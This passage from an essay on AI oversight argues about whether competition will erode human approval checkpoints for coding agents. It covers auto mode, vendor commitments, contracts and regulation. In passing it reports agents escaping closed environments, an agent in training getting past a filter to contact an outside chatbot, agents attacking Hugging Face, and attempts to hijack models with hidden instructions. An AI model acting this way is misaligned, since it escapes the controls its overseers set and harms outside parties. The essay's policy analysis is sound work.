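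Customers can use Claude Code through Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic offered auto mode as an option in August 2026 and planned to make it the default. Microsoft tells the public that people must stay in control, yet it could earn money when a customer hands approvals to a classifier. This doesn't break the Code, and auto mode may well be safer than the prompts it replaces, but customers who find the Code's limits inconvenient can choose a different model through Microsoft.

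In Microsoft's own agents, the human decision comes near the end. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, introduced a Copilot agent in May 2025 that works in the background and then submits a draft change. By default, a person had to approve the draft before GitHub's automated build and deployment steps would run. That approval is a real checkpoint, but nobody has to look at the work before the draft is ready.

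In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*) that he and his colleagues were "accelerationists" who nevertheless wanted constraints. He said that gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". Requiring people to approve every round of self-improvement would slow the process that Suleyman expects to produce those gains.

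His public position has become stricter since then. In NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he argues that developers must be able to contain a system before they try to align it with human values. On 30 November 2026 he told Axios that developers should "stop entirely" rather than build what they cannot align, as reported in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). In the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Глава Microsoft призвал прекратить разработку систем ИИ* (2026), he calls for an end to the development of systems that developers can't control and a slowdown in AI development generally, though the headline omits the restriction to uncontrollable systems.

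Neither report gives criteria for deciding that a system can't be controlled, or identifies who at Microsoft would decide. The promise has also required fairly little sacrifice so far. In late 2025 Suleyman expected his team to need another year or two to produce frontier models, so Microsoft was promising not to release something it didn't have. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* argues that voluntary commitments are tested most when keeping them becomes commercially inconvenient. For Microsoft, that test could begin in 2027, when the revised Code is due to guide MAI models that compete with Claude and GPT for customers.

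### Whether competition removes the checks

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may feel forced to use them widely and cut back on expensive human verification, or else lose out to competitors that do.

This could happen even if nobody wants it. Suppose two suppliers each earn $10 million a year while both keep their evening reviews. If one drops them, it wins customers and earns $13 million, while the other earns $5 million. If both drop them, they share the customers equally again but have to pay for more accidents, so each earns $8 million. The suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns $3 million more by dropping its reviews whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both keep them than if they both drop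 them.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in reply, in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025), that organisations have options besides constant approval and loss of control, because they already delegate work to people whose aims may differ from theirs. For example, they give employees keys to only some doors and have colleagues check important work before it takes effect. Lee doesn't defend permission prompts, though. While testing Claude Code, he often didn't understand what he was approving and soon allowed many commands in advance.

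Lee argues that some of these methods suit agents even better than people. A company can create a fresh copy of an agent for each task and lock it into a separate environment with only the files that the task needs. Nobody has to watch each step, because the company can delete a bad result. Automatic tests and an experienced developer check the work before the company releases it, first to a small share of users. As agents take over routine coding, programmers would have more time for such reviews.

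Both sides expect approval of individual steps to disappear. They disagree about whether organisations will keep less demanding checks when those start to reduce sales, and auto mode provides some evidence for each side. Anthropic removed human approvals partly because they slowed customers down, as Bengio and Hinton predicted. But it replaced them with a classifier that caught more dangerous commands than the approvals had, and Nuro's engineers still review the finished changes, as Lee recommended.

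That last review is less certain to survive. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, since busy developers may have adopted it first, but somebody has to read the extra changes. The company that He and colleagues studied apparently had the review process Lee relies on, and its reviewers still couldn't keep up as output grew.

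Lee wrote before agents had broken out of closed environments on the scale seen in 2026. OpenAI's long-horizon model escaped from the kind of closed environment meant to make supervision unnecessary. The comparison with employees also weakens as agents get faster, because a manager who checks once a day may have several weeks' worth of work to review instead of one day's. Lee's methods remain sensible for the migration, most of which can happen on a copy, but they require the retailer to pay for enough reviewers and to test the closed environment.

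### What customers pay for

The numbers in the two-supplier example hold only if customers reward speed. If enough of them preferred a supplier that could show who had approved a risky step, a supplier that dropped its reviews would lose money. Business customers have reasons to prefer the first kind of supplier, since they need reliable results and, when something goes wrong, have to explain to their own customers, auditors or courts who allowed it.

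The companies in Vorwerck's account partly behave this way. Before auto mode existed, Nuro couldn't skip permissions because of security and legal concerns, so Zhou began building a system that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He still checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. At Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, Chad Kunsman approves each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let Claude send messages to other people without approval.

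Anthropic also caters to this caution. It left auto mode optional for large enterprises at first so their administrators could review the change, and it lets them lock the setting or turn auto mode off for the whole organisation. It also advertises an outside evaluation in which none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against an OpenAI model in a similar mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of that mode, so the comparison may be out of date. Even so, the two companies now compete on how safely an agent works without a person. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) likewise presents governance as giving customers "justified confidence".

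Survey evidence is sparse and already old. In a Gartner survey from mid-2025, 15% of 360 managers responsible for business software said they were considering, testing or using fully autonomous agents. That suggests most buyers wanted some human involvement, but they may have simply doubted the quality of the agents available at the time. The survey doesn't show that anyone would pay more for a checkpoint.

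The customer stories come from a vendor that chose satisfied customers, and they describe what people do after buying, not why they bought. They still show which checks customers keep. These customers stopped approving routine steps but kept human checks on live systems, outgoing messages and finished work. None of them mentions wanting a timed checkpoint. A supplier could probably sell the retailer a stop before the deletion, but it would have to explain why an engineer should spend two hours on Monday's list.

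### Ways to hold or relax the rule

A supplier that wants to keep its reviews can commit to them itself or have others hold it to them. The table applies six ways of doing this to the firm that bid 102 hours.

| Method | What the supplier would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set in advance | Drop a review only after software has passed an agreed test | The supplier can change the threshold |
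| Published run lengths | Report the longest stretches of work that nobody reviewed, and what went wrong in them | Buyers may treat long runs as a recommendation |
| Outside audit | Let someone else inspect logs and plant faults | The auditor needs real access and independence |
| Contract | Pay for lost records unless it can show that a person approved the deletion | Harm to outsiders may not be covered |
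| Law | Keep the stops that every supplier must keep | Legislators are slow and tend to write general duties |
| Agreement among suppliers | Keep the same stops as its competitors | Any member gains by quietly breaking it |

With a threshold, the supplier can relax the rule for a good reason. It might agree to replace the engineer's review of the program list once software has found 29 planted omissions in a row, which would rule out a miss rate above 10% with 95% confidence. The supplier should also compare the software with a reviewer who has enough time and evidence. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison was fair for a product whose users do click through prompts, but a catch rate of 13.6% would be a very low standard for Monday's review.

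Companies can move their own thresholds, however. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that cares more about safety than most concluded that it shouldn't pause alone, which is close to what Bengio and Hinton predicted.

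OpenAI's behaviour that September suggests the opposite. Its chief executive said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Days later, an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI chose to do this even though its competitors didn't have to do the same.

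But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. *AI #195*, a later issue of Zvi's AI newsletter, lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the company's new models, so the pause didn't keep it off the market for long. Both cases concern the training and release of models, not stops within a customer's run, and two cases can't establish a pattern. They do fit the idea that companies find it easier to stop after an incident than to keep a promise about a future one. Willingness to stop after an incident is a poor basis for a rule about checkpoints, which are supposed to work before anything has gone wrong.

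Published figures would at least let outsiders notice when a rule weakens. Developers already advertise similar figures. Anthropic, for example, claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, which also means that people are asked for decisions much less often. To judge whether that is safe, a customer would need to know how long the longest runs went without a human decision, what the agents could change during that time, and how many serious faults people found later.

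An outside auditor could check those figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman then said OpenAI would offer the same, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident* (Herrera, 2026). Suleyman supports disclosing models' capabilities to responsible third parties, but in the same article he lists what still had to be settled, including who counts as neutral, what the evaluators would do and when they would start. By the time of Zvi's newsletter, OpenAI had introduced evaluators whom he calls only "somewhat embedded".

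The retailer can write a contract without waiting for any of this. Hennis advises buyers to treat Microsoft's Code as evidence of what a supplier intends, not as a control. The contract can list the points where the agent must stop for approval, require a record of each decision and forbid the supplier to change the model or its approval settings without notice. A supplier that has to pay $50,000 for records lost in an unapproved deletion has a direct reason to keep the stop. A contract works less well when an agent harms someone who isn't a party to it, as happened when agents attacked Hugging Face.

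A law can protect outsiders. In the two-supplier example, any penalty above $3 million would make keeping the reviews the better choice for both suppliers. In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including mandatory government checks and the power to block dangerous models, ПРАЙМ reports. Suleyman has also defended regulation, but President Trump opposes rules that he thinks would stifle the industry. A law about which models may be released also would not specify how often someone must check a three-day migration. A required stop before irreversible actions would probably be easier to write into law and enforce than a required interval between checks.

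Developers could instead agree on a common rule. Herrera writes that competitors that jointly slow down may break antitrust law, and that AI executives have suggested they would need the government's consent. An agreement to report in the same way how long agents run without review might raise fewer objections than an agreement to limit those runs, since each company would still decide how long its agents run. It would also make cheating easier to detect if the developers later agreed on a limit.

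The retailer can act sooner within its own organisation. It should lock its approval settings, because otherwise a supplier's new default could remove a checkpoint without anyone deciding to. It should also require someone outside the migration team to agree before anyone drops a checkpoint, because the engineer who has to stay until the agent stops at six has an incentive to decide that the evening review isn't needed.
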